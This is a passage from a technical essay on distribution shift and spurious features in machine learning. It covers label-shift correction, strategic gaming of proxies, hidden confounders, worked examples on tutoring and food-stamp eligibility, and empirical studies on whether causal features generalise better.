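A simple correction, described in *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023), makes the symptom trustworthy again. One multiplies the system's probability for each label by the ratio of that label's new frequency to its old one, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

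P′(Y | X) ∝ P(Y | X) × P′(Y) / P(Y).

For a person with the symptom, the hospital's system gives a 90% chance of being sick and a 10% chance of being healthy. Multiplying each by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one gives 90% × 0.01/0.5 = 1.8% for sick and 10% × 0.99/0.5 = 19.8% for healthy. After rescaling so that the two sum to 100%, the chance of being sick is 1.8/21.6, or 8.3%, as in the table.

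This requires the new prevalence, which the hospital may not know. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate it without any new diagnoses. In their example, a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, suddenly flags 5% of patients in January. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the rise must come from a change in prevalence. In the screening example, the system flags 10.8% of people. It would flag 10% if everyone were healthy and 90% if everyone were sick, so the prevalence must be (10.8 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 1%. The method works for any system that flags the sick and the healthy at different rates, provided that P(X | Y) has not changed.

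The system's original probabilities also have to be accurate, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proposes calibrating the system first. For example, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of disease should be sick. Developers may also need to change a threshold they tuned at the old prevalence.

An evaluator can therefore choose between the two tests of invariance by asking whether operators will correct the system for prevalence after deployment. If they will, a stable P(X | Y) is enough. Otherwise, P(Y | X) must be stable too.

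The correction calibrates the probabilities but does not strengthen the evidence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed. The organisers scored each system as if there were 100 images without cancer for every image with it. One measure was the share of alarms that were correct with the threshold set to catch 90% of the cancers.

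For one team's system, this share was 1.5% at the realistic ratio and 16.3% on the full dataset, where cancer was much more common. The system's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random image with cancer above a random image without it, does not depend on prevalence. It was nearly the same in the two evaluations (0.832 and 0.820), which suggests that prevalence explains most of the difference in the share. A second team recalibrated its system for the 100:1 ratio. Recalibration changes the probability attached to each image but not the order of the images, so it cannot reduce the number of false alarms at a given detection rate.

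### When people act on the proxy

The case for the causal definition is strongest when somebody intends to change the feature. Schölkopf and colleagues mention the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. A statistician could use the number of storks to predict births, but releasing more storks would not raise the birth rate.

People judged by a system may also change the feature. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Once applicants know this, some will contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule has improved its applicants. If instead skill leads engineers to contribute more, the extra contributions leave skill unchanged. Miller and colleagues call a rule's effect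 improvement if people's responses raise the average value of the label, and gaming if not.

Suppose half the applicants are skilled, and that 90% of the skilled and 10% of the unskilled have a long record of contributions. An applicant with a long record then has a 90% chance of being skilled. If half of the unskilled applicants without a long record now pad theirs, 55% of the unskilled have one, and the chance falls to 62%. Correcting for prevalence would make the estimate worse. The share of applicants with a long record has risen from 50% to 72.5%, from which the method of Lipton and colleagues would give an estimate that 78% of applicants are skilled. The true figure is still 50%, because the padding changed P(X | Y), not the frequency of the label.

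Relying on a proxy does not always lead to gaming, however. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only an effect of the label, but people find it easier to raise the effect and the cause together than to raise the effect alone, so the rule leads to real improvement. For example, perhaps the easiest way to build a long record of useful contributions is to learn to program well. Predicting how people will respond therefore requires knowing how hard each change is for them as well as the direction of causation.

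Causal direction still matters when a rule is meant to induce improvement. Miller and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that anyone who could always design such a rule, where one exists, could also work out the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. A company that wants better engineers, and not just a good forecast of who is skilled today, therefore needs to know what causes skill.

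People can also make a proxy less reliable without thinking about the system that uses it. Many flu patients take fever-reducing pills because they feel ill. If a clinic starts measuring temperatures after patients have taken the pills, P(high temperature | flu) falls just as it would if they were trying to hide their fevers.

### Proxies that nobody can manipulate

The argument from gaming doesn't apply to forecasting tides from moonlight, because nobody can move the moon to change the forecast. But disturbances can still change the light reading without changing the tide. On a cloudy coast, a dark night may mean a new moon and a large tide, or a half moon behind clouds and a small tide. New streetlights beside the sensor would make every night look like a full moon.

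The Barrett's competition shows that a shift can be severe without manipulation. Patients cannot choose how the lining of the gullet looks to a camera. Even so, the system from the University of Tokyo had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-out parts of the training data and only 0.771 on the organisers' development set. At the threshold that catches 90% of cancers, 1.1% of its alarms were correct, barely more than the 1% that random flagging would give. Prevalence cannot explain the fall in AUROC. The training images came from two Dutch centres, whereas the organisers drew the private images from twelve, and some training images contained compression artefacts that the test images lacked. This result is not enough to tell whether cancer itself looked different in the new images or the system had relied on something else in the old ones.

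How large a disturbance has to be before a proxy does more harm than good is a matter of arithmetic in simple cases. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse an outcome with two causes, C₁ and C₂, of which only C₂ is on record. A proxy X also depends on both causes:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

C₁, C₂ and the two noise terms each have a variance of 1. X does not affect Y, but it carries information about the missing cause. If nothing disturbs the training data, the formulas of Zuo and Wang give a mean squared error of 2 for the best rule that uses C₂ alone and 1.5 for the best rule that uses C₂ and X. Extra noise in X with a variance of 1 would raise the error of the rule that uses X to 1.75, which is still lower than 2. The two rules have the same error when the extra noise has a variance of 2, and with more noise than that, the rule that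 uses X is worse.

The causal definition classifies X the same way at every level of noise. It correctly identifies X as a feature whose relation to the outcome can change, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely that change is and how large it would be. In a simulation by Machlanski and colleagues, the rule that used every feature did better than the causal rule when the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, and worse when that relation reversed.

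A forecaster may not be able to tell from unlabelled data which situation they are in. Zuo and Wang compare an environment where C₁ becomes more variable with one where X becomes noisier. If the added variance is the same, the data on C₂ and X look identical in both. With an added variance of 4, the rule that uses the proxy has an error of 2.5 in both environments, while the rule without it has an error of 6 in the first and 2 in the second. To choose between the rules, the forecaster needs either labelled cases from the new environment or outside knowledge of which variable changed.

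## Can a true cause of the label be an unreliable feature?

A feature can cause the label and still have a different relation to it in each environment, as shape did in some variants of Colored MNIST. Such a feature is spurious under the invariance definition but not under the causal one. Moonlight is the opposite case, since it is a stable sign of the tide but doesn't cause it. In practice, a cause's relation to the label can change because the rule that determines the label changes, because the feature comes to mean something else, or because an unrecorded cause becomes more or less common.

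### Different rules for the same label

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that each US state has its own eligibility rules for food stamps, a benefit that helps poor households buy food. Suppose that every eligible household receives the benefit, and that the monthly income limit is $2,000 in one state and $2,800 in another. Income causes the label in both states, because a large enough pay rise would end any household's eligibility. But the probability of receiving food stamps given a monthly income of $2,400 is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

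Income can still improve predictions in the other state. Suppose that in both states 30% of households earn less than $2,000, 20% earn between $2,000 and $2,800, and 50% earn more. A system trained in the state with the $2,000 limit learns to predict that households earning less than $2,000 get food stamps. In the state with the $2,800 limit, it classifies 80% of households correctly. Without income, it would always predict "no", the more common answer in training, and classify 50% correctly. Income is therefore not spurious for this target under the target-distribution definition.

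*A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) defines a shift in mechanism as a change in the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. It also describes a narrower case, an edge-strength shift, in which only some of the arrows into the variable change. If two states had different income limits but treated household size the same way, only the arrow from income to food stamps would differ.

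Labels that people assign can shift in the same way. Suppose a company has annotators mark abusive comments, then rewrites its guidelines so that insults aimed at politicians no longer count. A comment calling a senator an idiot changes from abusive to acceptable, although its words and meaning are the same. A system trained under the old guidelines will lose accuracy on the new labels even if it relied only on the features its makers intended. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a medical example, in which revised treatment protocols change the outcomes of patients with the same recorded features.

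### Words that reverse their connotation

If the label is a reader's judgement of whether a review is favourable, the review's words are among the label's causes, because replacing one can change the judgement. But readers in different periods and communities may judge the same word differently. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimate that more than 5% of positive or negative English words switched from one sentiment to the other over 150 years. "Terrific", for example, was once strongly negative.

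The researchers had no ratings of these words from people in the 1850s, so they estimated them from text. Their method starts from a few words with a fixed connotation, such as "good" and "horrible", links words that occur in similar contexts, and rates each word by how closely it connects to the positive and negative starting words. They checked it on text from the 2000s against an existing list of rated words. It ranked a random positive word above a random negative one 84% of the time, so some of the apparent switches may be errors. Hamilton and colleagues also applied the method to 250 Reddit communities and found that "soft" has a very different sentiment among sports fans than among collectors of toy animals.

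A system that learned from modern reviews that "terrific" is praise would misjudge many Victorian ones. When Victorian reviews are the target, the word is spurious under both the invariance and the target-distribution definitions. It causes the label in both periods, but its effect has reversed. Replacing "good" with "terrific" keeps a review favourable now but could have made it unfavourable then. Knowing that a feature causes the label is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of its effect in another setting.

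### Tutoring in two schools

A cause can also be unstable when its effect is the same everywhere. Suppose that each weekly hour of tutoring raises a pupil's exam score by 2 points, and that starting the year behind lowers it by 20:

score = 70 + 2 × hours − 20 × behind.

Here "behind" is 1 for pupils who started behind and 0 for the others, and nobody recorded it. None of the pupils in School A started behind. All of the pupils in School B did, so the school gives them more tutoring. Each school has three pupils, with these scores:

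| Hours of tutoring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 72 | 74 | 76 | | |
| School B | | | 56 | 58 | 60 |

Within each school, an extra hour of tutoring goes with 2 more points. But the line that best fits all six pupils is score = 78 − 4 × hours, so in the pooled data an extra hour goes with 4 fewer points. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in the earlier example of exercise and cholesterol. Starting behind is a hidden confounder here because it leads to more tutoring and also lowers the score.

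More tutoring would raise any pupil's score, so tutoring is not spurious under the causal definition, but it is spurious under the invariance definition because a pupil with 3 hours scores 76 in School A and 56 in School B. Suppose that in a School C all the pupils started behind but get only 1, 2 or 3 hours, because the school can't afford more, and so score 52, 54 and 56 respectively. The next table compares four rules by their typical error, the square root of the mean squared error.

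| Rule | Typical error in A and B | Typical error in C |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore tutoring and always predict 66 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| Pooled line, 78 − 4 × hours | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| True effect with a single constant, 60 + 2 × hours | 10 | 10 |
| A separate line for each school, 70 + 2 × hours in A and 50 + 2 × hours in B | 0 | 20 with A's line, 0 with B's |

The rule with the true effect does worse in the two training schools than ignoring tutoring. But it is off by 10 points in all three schools, whereas the pooled line fails badly in School C, where the usual link between starting behind and getting more tutoring does not hold. Tutoring is spurious for School C under the target-distribution definition, because a system that learned the pooled line would do better there without using tutoring. In a new school just like School B, the pooled line would do better than ignoring tutoring, with a typical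 error of 6.3 against 8.2.

A head teacher who relied on the pooled line would cut tutoring, and pupils would lose 2 points for every hour cut. The causal definition is the right one for such a decision, as it was in the stork example.

The scores alone do not show why the two schools differ. The table would be identical if School B's pupils had not started behind but its examiners had marked 20 points more strictly. In that case, recording who started behind would not help, and the remedy would be to adjust the marks. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* notes more generally that a changed mechanism, a shifted hidden confounder and selection bias (data that leave out some cases more than others) can all look the same in P(Y | X) but need different solutions.

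### What hidden confounding does to the usual invariances

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounders explain why methods that search for invariant relations often do no better than ordinary training. They start from three causal graphs with a hidden variable U whose distribution differs between environments. If the label causes the features and U influences only the label, the result is label shift. If the features cause the label and U influences only the features, the result is covariate shift. If U influences both, neither P(X | Y) nor P(Y | X) has to be stable. Only the relation between features and label for a given value of U stays fixed, and U is not recorded in the data.

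They simulated a case like the two schools. A linear model trained on X alone learned a falling trend, although Y rose with X inside every environment. Invariant risk minimization behaved similarly, as did Group DRO and VREX, two other methods intended for new environments. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, and VREX penalises differences in error between environments.

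Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, let the model recover the rising trend. The same method works for Schools A and B, where pupils average 2 and 4 hours of tutoring. The rule 90 + 2 × hours − 10 × (the school's average hours) predicts all six scores exactly. But pupils in School C also average 2 hours, so the rule makes the same adjustment as for School A and overestimates every School C score by 20 points. Summary statistics can replace the hidden variable only while that variable keeps influencing the features in the same way.

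Reddy and colleagues also offer a proof about predictive information, the number of bits by which a system's prediction reduces uncertainty about the label. (One bit settles a fair coin toss.) They claim that when U influences both X and Y, predictive information equals the information that the features carry about the label within each environment, minus the part of the features' information that the prediction doesn't use. The abstract of *When Shift Happens*, in the version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, concludes that generalization "requires learning environment-specific relationships".

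The equation does not hold in general, and the two schools are a counterexample. For a pupil picked at random from the six, the hours of tutoring carry 2.25 bits of information about the score, but only 1.58 bits within a school. The pooled line gives each number of hours a different prediction, so it uses all the information in the hours, and the two figures would be equal if the equation held. The proof relies on two inequalities that can both be true only if both are equalities, so the result holds only in special cases.

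The weaker claim, that good prediction may need environment-specific relations, still holds without the equation. Separate lines for Schools A and B predict scores without error, and no single rule based on hours can do the same, because pupils with 3 hours score 76 in one school and 56 in the other. But "requires" is still too strong, because someone forecasting scores in School C has to choose one of the two lines, and the wrong choice gives a larger error than ignoring tutoring.

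### Non-causal features as stand-ins

Suppose the school office puts a sticker on the file of every pupil who starts the year behind. The sticker has no effect on exam scores, so it is spurious under the causal definition. But a system that uses both hours and stickers can learn to predict 70 + 2 × hours for pupils without a sticker and 50 + 2 × hours for pupils with one. These predictions are right in all three schools because the relation between hours and scores is stable once the system accounts for the sticker.

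Reddy and colleagues call such features informative covariates. They argue that adding them provides more information about the label within each environment and reduces concept shift. In a simulation, they gave a model up to 20 noisy proxies for U, and its error fell as they added more. With a single proxy, the error was lower when the proxy was less noisy. One step in their proof that concept shift falls holds only "usually", which is a reason to treat the result as a tendency. If the office in School C had no stickers, a system relying on stickers would treat School C's pupils like those in School A.

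For real data, they used eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tasks with yes/no labels described in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They trained five kinds of system on three nested feature sets that Nastl and Hardt had drawn up for an earlier comparison. The "causal" set contains only features with a well-established influence on the label. The "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is likely but unconfirmed, or might run in both directions. The last set contains every feature. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

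| System | Familiar environments: causal / arguably causal / all | New environments: causal / arguably causal / all |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 81.2 / 84.8 / 85.2 | 69.9 / 76.7 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 81.9 / 83.6 | 69.7 / 73.8 / 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 / 83.8 / 78.4 | 69.6 / 73.5 / 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.9 / 68.2 / 71.2 | 61.2 / 63.0 / 64.9 |
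| VREX | 54.4 / 62.3 / 59.7 | 56.6 / 63.5 / 63.1 |

All five systems were least accurate in new environments when restricted to the causal features, but most of the improvement from adding features came from the arguably causal ones. For XGBoost, these raised accuracy in new environments by 6.8 points, and the remaining features added only 0.3. For three of the five systems, the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy. These results fit the explanation that the causal set was missing some causes at least as well as the explanation that non-causal proxies improved accuracy.

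The direct evidence for hidden confounding in these datasets is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much concept shift each one has, but seven of the eight estimates exceed one bit, the most information there can be about a yes/no label. They also asked a language model to suggest hidden confounders, and its suggestions for food stamps included regional assistance policies and local economic conditions. These are reasonable hypotheses, but a difference in eligibility rules could produce a similar shift without any confounder.

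### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how often P(Y | X) changes in tabular data about people and traffic in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, to predict things like income and the length of taxi rides, then tested them on data from other places or years. To explain each drop in accuracy, they compared accuracy in the training and test settings on cases with similar features. They attributed any drop on these cases to a change in P(Y | X), and the rest to a change in the mix of cases.

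Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 of their pairs of settings. In 87.2% of these, a change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half the loss. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of 80% for losses "primarily" due to such changes.) For example, it accounted for all of a 16.1-point loss between taxi rides in New York and Bogotá. But it explained only 13% of a 6.4-point loss when a system trained on New York State's 2010 public health insurance data was tested on the 2017 data.

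These figures describe only large losses. Liu and colleagues compared demographic groups in several popular datasets, in one case training on white men and testing on non-white women, and found that the relation between features and label largely carried over. They expect P(Y | X) to change less often for images and text than for tables, because an image or text usually contains most of what an annotator needs to choose the label. They conjecture that P(Y | X) changes in tables because important features are missing.

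### "Some of the causes are missing"

Anyone who expects causes to be stable can reply that the fault lies with the list of recorded features. Zuo and Wang write the reply as a formula. In the simplest case, with a single hidden cause U,

Pᵉ(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) × Pᵉ(U = u | X).

P(Y | X, U) is the full mechanism, and it has no superscript because it is the same in every environment, but Pᵉ(U | X) can vary. Among pupils with 3 hours of tutoring, none in School A started behind, and their average score is 76. All of those in School B started behind, and their average is 56. In a school where half of them started behind, the average would be 66, even though tutoring and starting behind had the same effects as before.

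The reply also covers the other two mechanisms. P(food stamps | income, the state's limit) is the same in every state, and the effect of "terrific" on a judgement may be stable once the reader's period and community are recorded. But the reply can be made to fit any case. If the state's name counts as a missing cause, every relation becomes stable by definition, because each name then has its own rule. The name is useless for a state that was not in the training data, whereas a system that has learned to compare income with the limit in dollars can apply that comparison to a new limit.

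Liu and colleagues tried to find a missing cause. A model trained to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000 was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The relation between features and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. The researchers guessed that language mattered in these jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. Accuracy was then 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. For South Dakota, where accuracy had originally dropped by 9.9 points, adding the same feature made no significant difference.

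The improvement in Puerto Rico does not prove that English was the missing cause. The system learned from Californians, among whom poor English may go with low pay, so adding English proficiency would lower its predictions for many Puerto Ricans. If pay is lower in Puerto Rico for unrelated economic reasons, those predictions would become more accurate. English proficiency might then be a stand-in for the local economy, like the sticker on the file.

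Proxies may not reveal the hidden variable even when nothing disturbs them. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) considers proxies that look the same under different values of the hidden variable. For example, if pupils who had changed schools also got a sticker, nobody could tell from the stickers which pupils had started behind. The paper proposes choosing additional proxies to measure, which helps only if someone can still collect them.

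Machlanski and colleagues noticed that some of the features classed as causal in census data had the largest concept shifts. They offer the same defence, but add that researchers can rarely claim to have recorded every cause. The defence therefore supports the theory but doesn't help a system that has to work with the recorded features. A search for invariance may not help such a system either. In Zuo and Wang's example with one recorded and one unrecorded cause, no subset of the recorded features has a stable relation to the outcome when the average of the unrecorded cause changes. A method that requires stability can then use only the overall average, and does worse than a rule based on the recorded cause.

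A few labelled cases from the target can remove the need to identify the missing cause. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, followed up the earlier study with 7,650 pairs of training and target states. They turned each person's record into text, converted the text into numbers with a language model, and trained a small neural network on the numbers. For predicting public insurance coverage, adjusting the network with 32 labelled cases from the target state improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The improvement was larger where P(Y | X) had changed more.

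In the tutoring example, someone who already knows from Schools A and B that each hour adds 2 points needs only one pupil's result from School C to predict the other scores there. A pupil in School C who had 1 hour of tutoring and scored 52 shows that the constant there is 50. The remaining predictions are then exact, even if nobody finds out that the pupils started the year behind.

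## Do causal features generalise better on real data?

Reddy and colleagues took their lists of causal features from a larger experiment in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt tested a belief that many researchers draw from the worst-case theorem, that a system restricted to causes of the label should generalise better to a new environment. They compared systems with and without the non-causal features on 16 real prediction tasks and found none where using only the causal features gave better accuracy.

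All 16 tasks have yes/no labels and tables of features, mostly about people. Fourteen of them come from TableShift. In the income task, a system predicts whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 a year. It is trained on data from eight of the nine US census divisions and tested on the ninth, New England. In another task, a system predicts deaths in intensive care. The training data covers patients with various kinds of insurance, but patients on Medicare, the public programme for older people, appear only in the test.

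### Sorting the features

Nobody knows the true causal graph for tasks like these, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by judgement, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and an effect in the opposite direction is hard to argue for. Their arguably causal set adds features whose influence on the label is less certain or may run both ways. They called a feature anticausal only if it met the same strict standard in reverse, with the label almost certainly affecting the feature.

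| Group | Features in the diabetes task | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Education, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status | 4 |
| Added in the arguably causal set | Body mass index, income, diet, alcohol, exercise, current smoking, mental health and others | 13 |
| Anticausal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke, heart disease, health insurance, time since last cholesterol check | 6 |
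| Other | State, year of the survey | 2 |

The causal set excludes body mass index (weight relative to height) because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. A predictor restricted to the causal set therefore had to predict diabetes without data on weight. In the two intensive-care tasks, the causal set contained only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, out of 7,491 features.

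Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude real causes, but the worst-case theorem assumes that the system has all the direct causes. The causal set probably omits some of them, and the arguably causal set probably includes some effects, so neither is the set that the theorem describes. However, a developer with the same data would have trouble choosing a better one.

### What happened on the 16 tasks

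For each task and each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had enough training environments for methods that compare them. They tried 50 settings of each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-back cases from the training environments. They measured the accuracy of the models on fresh cases from both the training and the new environments. The main comparison used about 42,000 models. From the chosen models, they kept those that no other model with the same features beat on both measures. This last step uses results from the new environment, so it shows the best each feature set can achieve. A developer without labelled cases from there might do worse.

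On all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new environments, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set on every task, again within the margin of error. On seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

The differences varied greatly in size. The ranges in this table are approximate because Nastl and Hardt plot their accuracies. Each range covers all the feature sets and a constant rule that always gives the more common answer.

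| Task | New environment | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in new environment | Drop for the constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 70–80% | 60–80% | 7.71 points |
| Diabetes | People who are not white | 87–88% | 82–84% | 4.70 points |
| Death in intensive care | Medicare patients | 90–96% | 87–89% | 3.85 points |

The choice of features made a large difference to accuracy on income but changed it by only about a point on diabetes, because most people do not have the disease and a constant rule is already right about them. Nastl and Hardt also computed balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with the label and people without it, so that a constant rule scores 50%. Their conclusions held on this measure too, but even the best predictors of diabetes scored only around 55%. No set of features worked well on that task, so the finding that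 using all features was best is weak there.

The 16 wins are less surprising in familiar environments than in new ones. A well-fitted model can ignore an extra feature, so extra features should rarely reduce accuracy on its training distribution. They can reduce accuracy in a new environment, which is where causal features were expected to do better.

Nastl and Hardt also compared how much accuracy each feature set lost between familiar and new environments. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. The drop was clearly smaller with the causal features on only one task, predicting death in intensive care, because the model using them predicted that every patient would survive. The drops with all features and with the arguably causal set were indistinguishable on 15 tasks.

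A smaller drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a system relied on more stable relations. The constant rule uses no features, yet it loses 7.71 points in New England because the proportion of high earners is different there. A rule that classified 80% of high earners and 80% of low earners correctly would lose nothing from the same change. More informative features can therefore reduce the drop just by making the system less dependent on the more common answer. Accuracy in the new environment is better evidence, and it is also what the target-distribution definition uses.

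The experiment is close to a direct test of whether the non-causal features are spurious on that definition, and it shows that, taken together, they were not spurious for these 16 targets. Nastl and Hardt also removed anticausal and other non-causal features one at a time. On the income task, accuracy in New England fell significantly when they removed marital status, insurance through an employer, or the year of the survey. They suggest that such features carry information about a person's economic circumstances, much as the sticker on a file carries information about who started the year behind.

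### A cause that hurt

To check whether their result depended on how they had sorted the features, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. On 13 tasks, no subset did significantly better than using all the features. The exception was a task from ASSISTments, an online learning tool, in which a model predicts whether a student will solve a problem on the first attempt. The model is trained on about 700 schools and tested on ten others.

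Every feature subset that beat the full set on this task left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. Some skills are harder than others, so skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. For these ten schools, it is spurious under the target-distribution definition but not under the causal one, as digit shape is in some variants of Colored MNIST.

Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result, but they report that the mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the ten new ones. The new schools may have practised skills that were rare in training, for which the models had learned unreliable rules. If so, the problem was too little training data on those skills rather than a change in how hard they are, and more data would make the feature useful again.

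### Adding the effects back

Nastl and Hardt considered some features anticausal in five tasks: predicting income, unemployment, diabetes, high blood pressure and poverty. Predictors that used only these features did not differ significantly from the constant rule on any task in familiar environments, and they did extremely badly on two tasks in new environments. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks.

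Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but it can happen quite simply. Suppose that 20% of people have a disease and that a symptom raises the probability to 30%. The most accurate rule that uses only the symptom still answers "no" for everyone, so the symptom adds no accuracy. If someone's age and weight already put the probability at 45%, an equally informative symptom raises it to about 58%, and the best answer changes to "yes". A feature that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can therefore still improve it when combined with other features.

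### Methods that look for causes themselves

Human judgement may be a poor way to find causes, and an algorithm might do better. Nastl and Hardt tried two kinds of method.

On eight tasks, Nastl and Hardt could use methods that learn from differences between training environments, including invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation (REx, called VREX in Reddy and colleagues' comparison). None of these methods, given all the features, did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal ones. Their accuracy usually fell between that of ordinary models trained on the causal set and ordinary models trained on the arguably causal set. Invariant risk minimization was indistinguishable from the causal set on three of the eight tasks, and REx on four. Nastl and Hardt mention two possible explanations, which accuracy alone cannot distinguish. The methods may have found something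 similar to the causal features, as intended, or they may just have predicted poorly.

They also ran causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer causes from data. Invariant causal prediction was practical on six tasks:

- On four (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission), no subset of features had a stable relation to the label.
- On voting, it reported no causes.
- On unemployment, it reported two features: the person's relationship to the head of the household, and whether the person had worked in the last week.

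Whether someone worked last week is surely an effect of being unemployed. But Peters and colleagues' guarantee against false causes does not apply to this task, because the environments were levels of education, and education affects unemployment directly.

The four rejections are a problem for the invariance definition. If no subset of features is stable, every subset is spurious, including the one that contains the best-established causes, and the definition gives an evaluator no way to prefer one feature to another. The rejections may be partly due to the amount of data. The income test used 121,154 people, enough for a statistical test to detect differences too small to affect anyone's predictions. An evaluator who wants to use the definition on data like these has to specify how large a difference counts as instability.

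Nastl and Hardt also tried two older algorithms, PC and FCI, which infer causal arrows by checking which variables remain associated once others are held fixed. PC reported causes on four of 14 tasks and FCI on one. Both reported high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, whereas Nastl and Hardt had classified it as an effect of diabetes. They ran a newer algorithm on a sample of 1,000 people to save memory, and the only cause of unemployment it reported was being born in South Dakota. Whenever one of the three main algorithms reported causes, predictors that used those causes did worse than predictors that used the arguably causal features.

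### Did the experiment test causal features at all?

Machlanski and colleagues accept these results but dispute what they mean. An appendix to Nastl and Hardt's paper plots how much each feature's relation to the label changes between the familiar and new environments. Machlanski and colleagues took the plots for the three tasks where using only the causal features did worst compared with using all features, and coloured them according to how Nastl and Hardt had sorted the features.

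In the income task, birthplace and race shift strongly, and both are in the causal set. In the public health coverage task, where the new environment consists of people with disabilities, age and difficulties with vision and thinking shift strongly, and these are also in the causal set. Many features outside the two causal sets hardly shift. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or hidden confounders disturbed the relations, and that a system with all the features did better because it had access to more stable ones.

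This is a plausible account of why the non-causal features helped, but there are reasons not to take it further. The measure of shift behaves strangely. For diabetes, the distance between environments is 0.10 for all the features together, but the scale for single features runs into the thousands. For high blood pressure, the figures are 0.04 and tens of thousands. Such numbers may indicate that a feature shifts, but they are a shaky basis for ranking features by how much they shift. The plots also treat each feature separately, and a feature can look unstable by itself because of what it is correlated with.

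A third explanation for a shifting cause is that its effect really does differ between places. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be universal. In their example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Birthplace could work the same way if employers in one region value a local background more than employers elsewhere. In that case, the sorting would be right, but the mechanism would have changed.

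The last reason concerns a criticism by Machlanski and colleagues, who regard it as a weakness that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether features were stable before putting them in the causal set. If only stable features could enter the set, the experiment could not have tested whether causes are stable, because the answer would have been "yes" by construction. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features and ran their main experiments before they analysed the shifts, which is the right order for testing the causal definition. Selecting features by their stability is reasonable, but it tests the invariance definition.

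Both sides agree on the theory. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict it and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues say much the same about the assumptions. They disagree about who should produce the next evidence. Nastl and Hardt put "the burden of proof" on advocates of causal methods, who they say should supply real datasets on which these methods work. A related charge is that benchmarks of this kind contain no harmful shift, which raises the question of what a good test would look like.

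### When the ranking reverses

The simulation in which Machlanski and colleagues reversed a non-causal relation used the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for a group of features they call non-causal, and s controls the relation between r and y. In training, s was 1. The predictor with all the features won when s was also 1 in the test, and the predictor with only x won when s was −1.

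The simplest version of the equation shows the size of the effect. Let a and b be 1, let r be a single feature, and let x, r and the noise be independent, each with variance 1. The predictor with both features learns x + r, and the other learns x. Their test mean squared errors are as follows.

| s in the test | Error using x and r | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
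| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The predictor that uses x alone predicts better when the relation falls below half its original strength, even if the relation does not reverse. After any smaller shift, the predictor with both features predicts better, even though one of the relations it uses has changed.

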